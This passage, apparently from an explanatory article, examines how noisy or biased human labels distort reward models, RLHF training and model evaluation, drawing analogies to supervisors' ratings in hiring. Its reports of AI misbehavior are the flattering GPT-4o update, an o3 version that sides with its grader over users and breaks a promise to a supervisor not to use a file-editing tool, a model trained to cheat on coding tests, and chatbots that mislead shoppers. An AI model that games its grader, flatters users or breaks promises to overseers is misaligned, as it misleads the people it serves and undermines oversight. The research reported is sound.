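| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

Pan and colleagues call these percentages estimated noise ratios, but nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were wrong. A label can contradict the model's prediction because the annotator made a mistake, the model is poor, or the annotator had an unusual but sensible view.

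Another study's results suggest that the 38.97 percent figure for HH-RLHF is too high to be a rate of random error. Half of the comparisons record which answer was more helpful, and the other half record which was less harmful. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports that a reward model trained on the helpfulness half agreed with 72.6 percent of the held-out helpfulness labels. No model can predict random errors, so at most 27.4 percent of those labels could be randomly wrong. For the whole dataset to reach 38.97 percent, more than half of the harmlessness labels would have to be wrong.

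The form of the labels may explain part of the difference between datasets. Pan and colleagues' method scores each answer separately, and for the three datasets with low percentages it could use ratings of single answers. HH-RLHF records only which of two answers someone preferred. A preferred answer can still be poor if the alternative was worse, so a program that treats every preferred answer as good and every rejected answer as bad would flag many correct labels.

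A low percentage doesn't guarantee good labels either. If a language model labels a whole dataset and always favors longer answers, a second model can learn the same bias and flag few labels. The same is true of a bias that most human annotators share. Pan and colleagues nevertheless used the three datasets with low percentages as "reliable ground truth proxies", flipped some of their labels, and tested how well various methods handled the errors. They acknowledge that their own method assumes correct labels are more consistent than wrong ones, and that it could fail when errors follow a consistent pattern.

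### Pooling people who want different things

A reward model trained on HH-RLHF can learn from labels based on different criteria, with no input showing whether an annotator was choosing the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context. It can also include who the annotator was or how that person understood the instructions.

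Researchers trained one reward model on each half of the dataset and a third on the whole dataset. They then gave all three models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful answer.

| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with helpfulness labels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
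| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

This can happen even if the annotators made no mistakes. A harmful answer is often more helpful in the narrow sense that it does what the user asked, and the pooled model has no way to determine when harm should override that. Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the answer itself accounted for 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels alone, 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone, and only 53 percent with both. Hidden context can therefore have a detectable effect on the predicted scores even when nobody recorded it.

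Pooling can also override a minority with more at stake. In the paper's example, a company asks users of a college-admissions chatbot whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, so its value is −1 for each of them and +10 for each of the others. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximize total benefit. But 80 percent of the labels favor leaving it out, so the learned gap is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4.

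If users had rated each answer on a common numerical scale, a model trained to minimize squared error would have learned the average, +1.2. Comparisons don't show how strongly each person prefers an answer, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average from them alone. They also warn that giving extra weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, so the average isn't always the better target.

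Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair equally common, the reward model instead ranks answers by their average win rate against the others, which is equivalent to an old voting rule called the Borda count. Random flips can therefore change the order after all if they are more common for some answers than for others. Suppose careful judges would prefer A to B 60 percent of the time, A to C 90 percent, and B to C 85 percent. A is a technical answer, so 40 percent of the labels in its comparisons flip, while none flip between B and C. A now beats B in 52 percent of labels and C in 58 percent, an average of 55 percent. B beats A in 48 percent and C in 85 percent, an average of 66.5 percent. The reward model ranks B first, although most labels still favor A over B.

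The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If three of five people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, A, C, then A wins 80 percent of its comparisons and B wins 70 percent. If the two who rank B first falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's share falls to 60 percent and B comes first. Paid annotators may not care enough to do this, but users who want a chatbot to favor their politics might.

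RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a few basic fairness conditions at once. Changing the voting rule therefore would not solve every problem, and developers have to choose which condition to give up.

Developers may also be unable to tell from the labels that groups disagree. If 60 percent of labels favor A over B, everyone might choose A 60 percent of the time, or 60 percent of people might always choose A while the rest always choose B. In both cases, the reward model learns a gap of 0.41 between the rewards for A and B. In the second case, its prediction that any given person has a 60 percent chance of choosing A is wrong for everyone. A 2026 paper, *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, argues that when groups have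 conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot reveal both the size of each group and what it wants, however many labels there are. To learn both, developers would need to record who made each choice and have the same people judge several pairs.

### How preference labels differ from performance ratings

Both preference labels and performance ratings contain rater effects and shared biases, but they arise under different conditions. Ordinary label noise, such as a mislabeled photograph of a digit, is a third case:

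| | Performance ratings | Ordinary label noise | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a fact to be wrong about? | Partly: the work had a certain quality, but people may weigh its parts differently | Usually | Sometimes: an answer may contain a false claim, but people may also want different things |
| How many people judge each case? | Often one, and few others know the work | As many as the developer pays for | As many as the developer pays for |
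| Who chooses the rater? | The worker's position in the organization usually determines it | The developer | The developer, unless ordinary users give the feedback |
| Does the rater have a stake? | Often: the rating can affect pay and a working relationship | Rarely | Rarely for paid annotators, sometimes for users |
| Can anyone get a better measure later? | Sometimes, such as sales or later performance | Often, by having an expert check the item | Sometimes, such as by running code, but rarely for tone or taste |

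Having annotators choose between two answers also removes the effect of differences in leniency, one of the largest problems in supervisors' ratings. An annotator who would score every answer 20 points too high still picks the same winner. But an annotator's preference for long or flattering answers still affects the choice.

Developers also have more control than employers over who judges what. They can send any pair of answers to a randomly chosen annotator, while a firm cannot repeat a year with its night-shift workers randomly assigned to new supervisors. Random assignment makes individual annotators' habits act more like random error, but it does not remove a preference shared by the whole pool.

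Testing whether people repeat their choices is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that for 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent of them would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. The repeats would help identify people who answer at random, but not someone who consistently misreads the instructions, because that person would choose the same answer every time.

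## Training a model to maximize a learned human judgment

If annotators overrate one answer in a hundred, a model that accurately predicts their judgments will overrate about one in a hundred too. But in RLHF, developers use such a predictor, called a reward model, to train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Training uses only the score, so it makes overrated answers more common along with good ones. An error that was rare in the preference labels can therefore become common in the language model's answers.

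### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the quality of answers follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent random error of the same size. Scores are then right on average. The winner's score is usually too high, because an answer can reach the top by being good or by being overrated, and most winners are a bit of both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of an answer with a given score. When both averages are zero, it is

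score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

The fraction is the reliability of the scores. Here it is one half, so half of the winner's score is error.

Now suppose the reward model scores 99 percent of answers perfectly, but one answer in a hundred is flattery that is worth −1 and scores 5. The average error over all answers is only 0.06 points, so a test on ordinary answers would make this reward model look excellent. These are the average results for the winner in both cases:

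| Answers to choose from | Score, random errors | Quality, random errors | Score, rare flattery | Quality, rare flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.87 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 4.09 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 5.00 | −1.00 |

When the errors are random, the developer gets half the quality that the scores indicate, but choosing among more answers still helps. When flattery is rare, choosing among ten answers works well because most sets of ten contain no flattery. A set of 1,000 almost certainly contains some, and a flattering answer gets the highest score. Pan and colleagues likewise argue that training a language model amplifies the errors a reward model has learned from noisy preferences.

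More labels would help if the reward model had simply seen too few examples of flattery, but not if the annotators themselves overrate it.

### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how quality changes as developers push harder for a high score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called its scores "gold". This model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model's answers for the smaller models' scores, using both best-of-*n* sampling and reinforcement learning.

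The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized answers had moved from the original model's. Their distance *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold scores fitted these formulas:

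best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and its training data. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

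Larger reward models and more labels improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model, but in these experiments the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

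The labels always favored the answer the gold model scored higher, so they contained no random errors. Over-optimization still happened because the smaller models had learned the gold model's preferences imperfectly. Simple random error cannot explain the fall in quality either, because quality keeps rising with the score when quality and error both follow bell curves, as in the first case in the table.

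The experiment also leaves out the gap between human judgments and the target outcome. The gold model was a reward model trained to predict people's preferences, so an answer that people overrate would probably get a high gold score too. With real annotators, quality could start to fall before any score based on human preferences did.

Over-optimization also occurs in direct preference optimization and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods when GPT-4 judged quality. A correction for answer length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for its effect. Such a law would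 help developers judge how far they can safely optimize against a given set of labels.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

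OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It adds that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

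A small change in the weight given to user feedback can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If feedback has weight *w* and the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, the flattering answer gets the higher combined score when 2*w* > 1 − *w*, or *w* > 1/3. Raising *w* from 0.30 to 0.35 is therefore enough to make training favor the flattering answer over the frank one.

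OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to training, so a preference for flattery could raise the test results as well as the reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release evaluations measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

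This is the company's early assessment of its own product, and it does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it found that memory sometimes made the flattery worse. The case is better evidence that people can approve of a model with a serious fault than of how much the thumbs data contributed to that fault.

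### Learning what the grader rewards

Reward training may also teach a model to track what the grader, meaning whatever scores its outputs, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. In one example, a version of OpenAI's o3 model replied with 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewards even ones.

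Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the two styles are swapped. Comparing the code the copies write shows whether the grader's rewards or the users' preferences have more influence.

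Højmark and colleagues compared four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over the run when two of those three conflicted with each other.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also reports a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

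| What the documents described | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The 87 percent is close to the late version's rate before it saw any of the documents, so learning that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty made little difference. But the broken promises nearly ended when the model learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

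The method also gave sensible results on models whose training was better understood. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. On one style of code, the average gap in the grader's favor was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating version. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had picked up the cheating less strongly.

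The trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. It was clear on some tasks but mixed on others. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code checker, so the study doesn't show that training on human preferences has the same effect. Training against a reward model could have that effect, since it rewards a language model for learning anything that reliably predicts a high score. If a model did learn to track its reward model, better labels might improve its behavior only where it expected to be scored.

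### Judging after the consequences

People often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that training on these ratings rewards a chatbot for making people too optimistic. They propose showing evaluators the likely consequences of the advice before asking for a judgment.

Let *s* be the state of the world when a conversation ends and *z* the person's state of mind. Let *U*(*s*, *z*) be the benefit the person can expect from what they do next. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values:

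foresight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from what the person believes

hindsight value = average of *U*(*s*, *z*), with *s* drawn from a world model's forecast

The chatbot's answer can change what the person believes, so it can raise the foresight value without helping the person. The developers can stop the answer from affecting the forecast of what is true by keeping the conversation out of the input to the world model, a program that predicts what will happen. The answer still affects what the person does, so bad advice lowers the hindsight value.

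Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The right television would be worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot falsely claims that one model has 8K, the customer may be 90 percent sure the claim is true and buy that model. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the hindsight value is −1 because the television lacks 8K. A truthful answer leads the customer to buy nothing, so both values are 0. Immediate approval therefore favors the false answer, even though the truthful one is better in hindsight.

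Liang and colleagues tested the idea on chatbots that advise people about shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see the features of three options, while the customer had to ask about them. For training, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome, and chose which of two conversations was better. The researchers collected 11,000 such comparisons for each setting. They scored a purchase that failed the customer's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

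In the shopping test, a small model trained on immediate judgments got an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true benefit to customers was −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the benefit to 0.18. When the small model also simulated the outcomes, which it did less accurately, the benefit was still 0.12. Both benefits are modest, since customers who bought nothing would have scored 0.

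The researchers then had 200 people shop using pre-written answers from another pair of chatbots. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether anything they had bought met their requirement. Buyers also decided whether to keep the product, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
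| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot.

Using a language model in place of customers weakens the training, though perhaps only slightly here. In a separate check on ten scenarios, the simulated customer always preferred the store that the majority of 30 people chose. The method also suits shopping for a product with one essential feature unusually well, because the outcome is soon known and easy to recognize.

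### When the later outcome is another rating

Hindsight corrects forecasting errors, but rater effects, shared biases and a motive to be lenient can still affect supervisors' ratings, even after a year of watching someone work.

OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o update has a similar limit. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* admits that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback" and says it will weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help if users came to regret trusting a flattering answer, but users who still enjoyed the flattery months later would keep rating it highly.

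Evaluators also see only part of what happened. In one failure that Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two qualify, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight presents the $950 one as the only choice. The customer buys it, and the simulated outcome would confirm that the racks adjust. The purchase is worth 770/950, or about 0.81 of the best possible result, but nothing the customer learns afterward reveals the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to the design, which gives evaluators information only about the chosen product.

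Simulated outcomes can introduce another error. Liang and colleagues point out that a chatbot gains nothing by misleading the customer about facts when the world model isn't given the conversation, but the world model's predictions can still be wrong. If it predicts success for too many new businesses, training will favor advice to start one, and the chatbot will select overrated plans much as best-of-*n* sampling selects overrated answers. A mistake about a television can be corrected with a product table, but few business plans have a comparable reference.

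### Answers that influence the people who check them

The evaluators in RLHS also read the chatbot's answers before they learn the outcome, and a first impression can affect how people interpret later evidence. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The freelancers first gave their own view, then read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, and its accuracy was 75 percent.

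The freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. The same happened in a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it.

The freelancers got 74 percent of the questions right, or 73 percent if they also received research suggestions written by GPT-4. Ten other people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored about 90 and 88 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60 percent. Seeing the answers may have pulled people toward GPT-4's own accuracy, raising some scores and lowering others. This reading is tentative because the comparison group had only ten people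 and they were not randomly assigned to it.

It is also unclear how much of the misplaced confidence came from GPT-4. On a hard question, people may find online sources that support the wrong option, whatever they read first. A larger randomized group without AI answers would have helped separate the two explanations.

The researchers' other experiment was better designed to show the effect of a conversation with a model, though it allowed no online research. Its 192 participants estimated the chance that each answer was right before and after questioning GPT-3.5. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave the model's usual answer by about 4.5 when that answer was correct and by about 2.2 when it was wrong. The participants ended up 71 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent for the model alone.

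If developers used such verdicts as labels, each answer would influence its own label. In the notation for labels, *S* would depend on how convincing the answer was, and training would favor wrong answers that pass a check. Adding more checkers would help little, because they would all read the same answer.

Half of the participants in the GPT-3.5 experiment first read the model's arguments for both options. They were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model usually got wrong. Developers could also ask evaluators for their own answer before showing them the model's, although the freelancers answered first and still became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes.

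Later outcomes are most useful as labels when they need little interpretation. A customer who learns that a new television lacks 8K will probably stop trusting the chatbot that recommended it. But a user who quits a job on a chatbot's advice may treat every good week afterward as proof that the advice was right, and still rate it highly in hindsight.

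## Scoring a model against flawed labels

Developers also use human judgments to test models. Wrong labels in a test can make a good model look worse than it is, and they can cause a worse model to outscore a better one.

On a test of 100 yes/no questions with 10 wrong labels, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90 percent because it disagrees with the 10 wrong labels. A second model that repeats five of the label errors and gets everything else right scores 95 percent, so it ranks above the first model despite answering five questions incorrectly.

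Each label error that a model copies adds to its score but not to its accuracy, while each one it avoids adds to its accuracy but not to its score. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong and the model copies a share *c* of those errors, then

score = accuracy + *e*(2*c* − 1)

The score is too low if the model copies fewer than half of the errors and too high if it copies more than half. These models all took the same test:

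| Model | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 90% |
| Copies half of the label errors, otherwise right | 95% | 95% |
| Copies all the label errors, otherwise right | 90% | 100% |
| Copies all the label errors and gets ten other questions wrong | 80% | 90% |
| Makes 5 percent errors, unrelated to the label errors | 95% | 86% |

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, point out that a score of 90 percent on such a test could come from a model that is 80 percent accurate or one that is perfect. To tell which, developers need to know both how often the raters are wrong and how the model's errors relate to the raters' errors.

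If the two are unrelated, a model with accuracy *a* scores *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*, and developers can solve for *a*. The model in the last row scored 0.86, so its accuracy is (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80, or 0.95. Under this assumption, wrong labels never change the ranking. But Resnick and colleagues consider the assumption generally unsafe, because models may rely on different features from people. A model trained on the same raters' labels may also have learned to repeat their mistakes.

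If 10 percent of the labels are wrong and nothing is assumed about which ones, a test score gives only a range for the model's accuracy. A model that scores 90 percent has an accuracy between 80 and 100 percent. One that scores 95 percent has an accuracy between 85 and 95 percent, because it can score above 90 only by matching some of the wrong labels. A model that scores less than 20 points higher than another could therefore be the less accurate of the two.

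Medical chatbots can rank differently on preference than on safety. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared how often people preferred each model's answers with how the model did on clinical safety criteria. Some of the most preferred models had high rates of safety failures, while some models with much better safety results ranked considerably lower on preference. The models didn't all face the same mix of cases, so the study can't give a definitive safety ranking, but it does show that developers who choose a model by preference may not get the safest one.

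### How many raters a model is worth

A score of 80 percent may be good if people would do no better on the same test. Resnick and colleagues define a model's rater equivalence as the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgment matches the model's performance. Measuring it requires labels from several people for each item. Researchers hold back one rater's labels, combine the labels of one or more of the others into a panel's answer, and score both the panel and the model against the held-back labels. They repeat this with different raters and larger panels until a panel does as well as the model.

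Suppose every question has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 80 percent of the time. Panels that decide by majority vote would then get these scores:

| Who answers | Agreement with one further rater |
|---|---|
| One rater | 68.0% |
| Panel of three | 73.8% |
| Panel of five | 76.5% |
| Someone who is always right | 80.0% |

A model that scores 75 percent on this test does better than three people voting together but not quite as well as five. The comparison also depends on how the researchers combine the people's labels, because a poor method lowers the panels' scores and makes the model look better.

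Rater equivalence measures a model against these raters. If they share a bias, larger panels reproduce it more faithfully. A model that has learned the bias can then match a very large panel, while an unbiased model might fail to match even a small panel.

Resnick and colleagues also object to the common practice of scoring a model against the raters' majority vote. They recommend scoring it against each rater separately and averaging the results when a question has no single right answer, or when missing an obvious case is worse than missing a borderline one. Suppose 90 percent of raters would remove one comment and 60 percent would remove another. Under majority scoring, a model loses one point for leaving up either comment. Under individual scoring, it gets 0.1 instead of 0.9 for leaving up the first and 0.4 instead of 0.6 for leaving up the second, so the penalty for the more obvious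 mistake is four times as large.

If there is a right answer and all mistakes are equally bad, developers should score models against the truth, such as a biopsy result. For cases where the truth is unavailable, Resnick and colleagues find no generally justified way to use human labels instead, and they prove that a larger panel of raters can make the ranking of models worse. Suppose one model gets every question right, while another gets 10 easy questions and 20 misleading ones wrong. Every rater gets the easy questions right, but each rater is right on the misleading ones only 30 percent of the time. When scored against a single rater, the perfect model leads by 10 points on the easy questions and trails by 8 on the misleading ones, so it ranks first. A majority of three raters is right on only 21.6 percent of the misleading questions, so the perfect model trails by about 11 points on them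 and ranks second.

Resnick and colleagues think this situation is uncommon, because a truth that nobody can observe is usually a matter of opinion. The hiring firm may be an exception, because job performance is partly a matter of fact, the firm can't observe it directly, and a poor hire may cost just as much when supervisors find the case hard to judge.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable ratings

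Psychologists have long adjusted for a similar problem when they test hiring methods against supervisors' ratings. As long as the errors in the ratings are unrelated both to performance and to the test scores, the correction for attenuation undoes their effect on the correlation:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

An observed correlation of 0.20 becomes about 0.28 if the reliability is 0.52 and about 0.25 if it is 0.65. By the same formula, even a perfect measure of performance would correlate with one supervisor's ratings at only √0.52, or about 0.72, if the reliability is 0.52.

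The correction estimates how well a test would predict the average rating from an unlimited number of similar supervisors. It does not improve the test. It also does not change the order of tests compared on the same ratings, because it divides every correlation by the same number.

The correction can also inflate a correlation that comes only from errors in the ratings. Suppose a model's inputs include each worker's department, and its predictions correlate at 0.30 with the ratings only because some departments have lenient supervisors. The correction raises this to 0.42, even though the predictions don't correlate with performance at all.

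### How much of a rating a test could predict

A test that correlates 0.20 with supervisors' ratings accounts for 4 percent of the variance in those ratings. Foster, Steel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Selection tests work better than we think they do* that this figure is misleadingly low. By their reading of earlier research, only 20 to 30 percent of the variance in ratings comes from the person rated. Most of the rest depends on who the supervisor is and how that supervisor views the worker, which a test can't measure if the applicant takes it before meeting the supervisor.

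Foster and colleagues therefore compare the 4 percent with a ceiling of about 25 percent of the variance in ratings, and conclude that the test explains 16 percent of the predictable variance. They also combine published correlations for ability tests, structured interviews, personality scales and measures of emotional intelligence. Together these measures account for 16.4 percent of the variance in ratings, or about 66 percent of the predictable variance. On this view, new hiring tests have little room to improve on the old ones.

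Oh and Le (2024), in *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness*, show that the proposal is the old correction in another form. Dividing 0.20² by 0.25 gives the same answer as correcting 0.20 with a reliability of 0.25, which yields 0.40, and then squaring it. The real disagreement is over the reliability, and Oh and Le prefer the 0.50 to 0.60 found in many meta-analyses. For an observed correlation of 0.20, the choice makes this difference:

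| Reliability | Corrected correlation | Share of predictable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.52 | 0.28 | 8% |
| 0.33 | 0.35 | 12% |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 16% |

Oh and Le also object to squaring the correlation. Other things equal, a test with a correlation of 0.40 is worth twice as much to an employer as one with 0.20, but squaring makes it look four times as good. They prefer operational validity, the observed correlation corrected for unreliable ratings and range restriction.

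Their most striking objection is weaker than it looks, because any reliability below 1 gives impossible results if the observed correlation is high enough. They note that a test with an observed correlation of 0.60 would explain an impossible 144 percent of the predictable variance. With a reliability of 0.52, the same problem appears at correlations above 0.72. A correlation of 0.60 would prove that the ceiling in that data was higher than 25 percent, and Foster and colleagues say that even the best tests rarely exceed 0.20.

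The ceiling also assumes that tests predict none of the variance that comes from supervisors and other sources. Ozkum (2024), in *Do selection tests "really" work better than we think they do?*, simulated 1,000 cases in which tests do predict some of it. The tests explained 16.6 percent of the variance in the simulated ratings. The ceiling method would convert this to 55.76 percent of the variance due to the person rated, but in the simulation the tests explained 9.8 percent of that variance.

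The simulation shows how much depends on the assumption, but the 9.8 percent figure is not evidence about real tests because it follows from how Ozkum built the data. Real tests could match it only if they predicted much of the variance due to supervisors, relationships and chance. That seems unlikely for an ability test. It is more plausible for an interview with the future supervisor, an exception that Foster and colleagues recognize, or for a machine-learning model with data on where each person will work.

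Foster and colleagues are right that 4 percent understates how well a test predicts what supervisors agree on. Their figure of 16 percent is probably too high for supervisors' ratings, because some of the studies behind the 25 percent ceiling also include ratings from peers and subordinates, who see different sides of a worker. About 6 to 12 percent is easier to defend, and the best figure for any one firm depends on its own ratings.

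None of these corrections removes a shared bias. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that such a bias raises both their ceiling and interrater reliability. Suppose performance accounts for 40 percent of the variance in ratings and an unrelated shared bias for 12 percent, so the reliability is 0.52. These are the results for two models:

| Model predicts | Correlation with ratings | After correction | Correlation with performance |
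|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Performance plus the shared bias | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

The correction makes the biased model look perfect and leaves the perfect model in second place.

### A test of research judgment

Some tests of advanced AI have the same difficulty because human opinion is the only available standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the label on 60 percent of 92 pairs. The estimate for human researchers was 77 percent.

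Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals that another model had written, with four researchers on each proposal. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussion, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53 percent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49 percent across all the revised scores, but agreement reached 68 percent for preferences that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion.

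The final test uses only such confident preferences, and only where the researcher's scores for the two proposals differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale. Each label is one person's opinion after talking to a colleague. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared each label with scores from researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the labeler. Different people often rated the two proposals in a pair, so the estimate sometimes combines two people's scores. Baig and colleagues think this makes their estimate of 77 percent slightly too low.

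A model can score above the 77 percent rate at which people agree. If every pair had a right answer and two equally accurate people made independent errors, 77 percent agreement would mean that each was right about 87 percent of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87 percent against their labels. Correcting Fable 5's score for the same rate of label error raises it only from 60 to about 64 percent, so random errors in the labels can't explain why it did worse than people.

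Chance makes the models' scores hard to interpret. On 92 independent pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 percent. Baig and colleagues put Fable 5 just above the range of chance and all the other models within it. But Fable 5 was the best of 19 models, and the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would typically score about 60 percent too. The pairs also reuse the same 50 proposals, which makes lucky scores more likely. However, Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent with more reasoning effort, and from 46 to 58 percent when it scored proposals one at a time. This suggests some real skill, although both results come from the same pairs.

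The lowest score was about 41 percent, which Baig and colleagues describe as no better than chance. With 19 models and so few pairs, one score that low may just be bad luck.

A score near chance can also come from a model that consistently applies the wrong standard. *TASTE* instructs both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it, but the models still gave this too much weight. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' scores rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which the same question had prompted both proposals. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

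A model that disagrees with the experts may be consistently applying a different standard. *TIGER* (2026) trained separate reward models on the research preferences of three language models and two people who had or were studying for PhDs. The reward model trained on the preferences of Haiku, an Anthropic model, agreed with Haiku on 91.7 percent of pairs but with one of the people on only 45.8 percent. Tested only on that person's labels, it would look no better than chance. If a model scored far below 50 percent on a large test, developers could reverse its answers to get a good predictor of the experts' choices.

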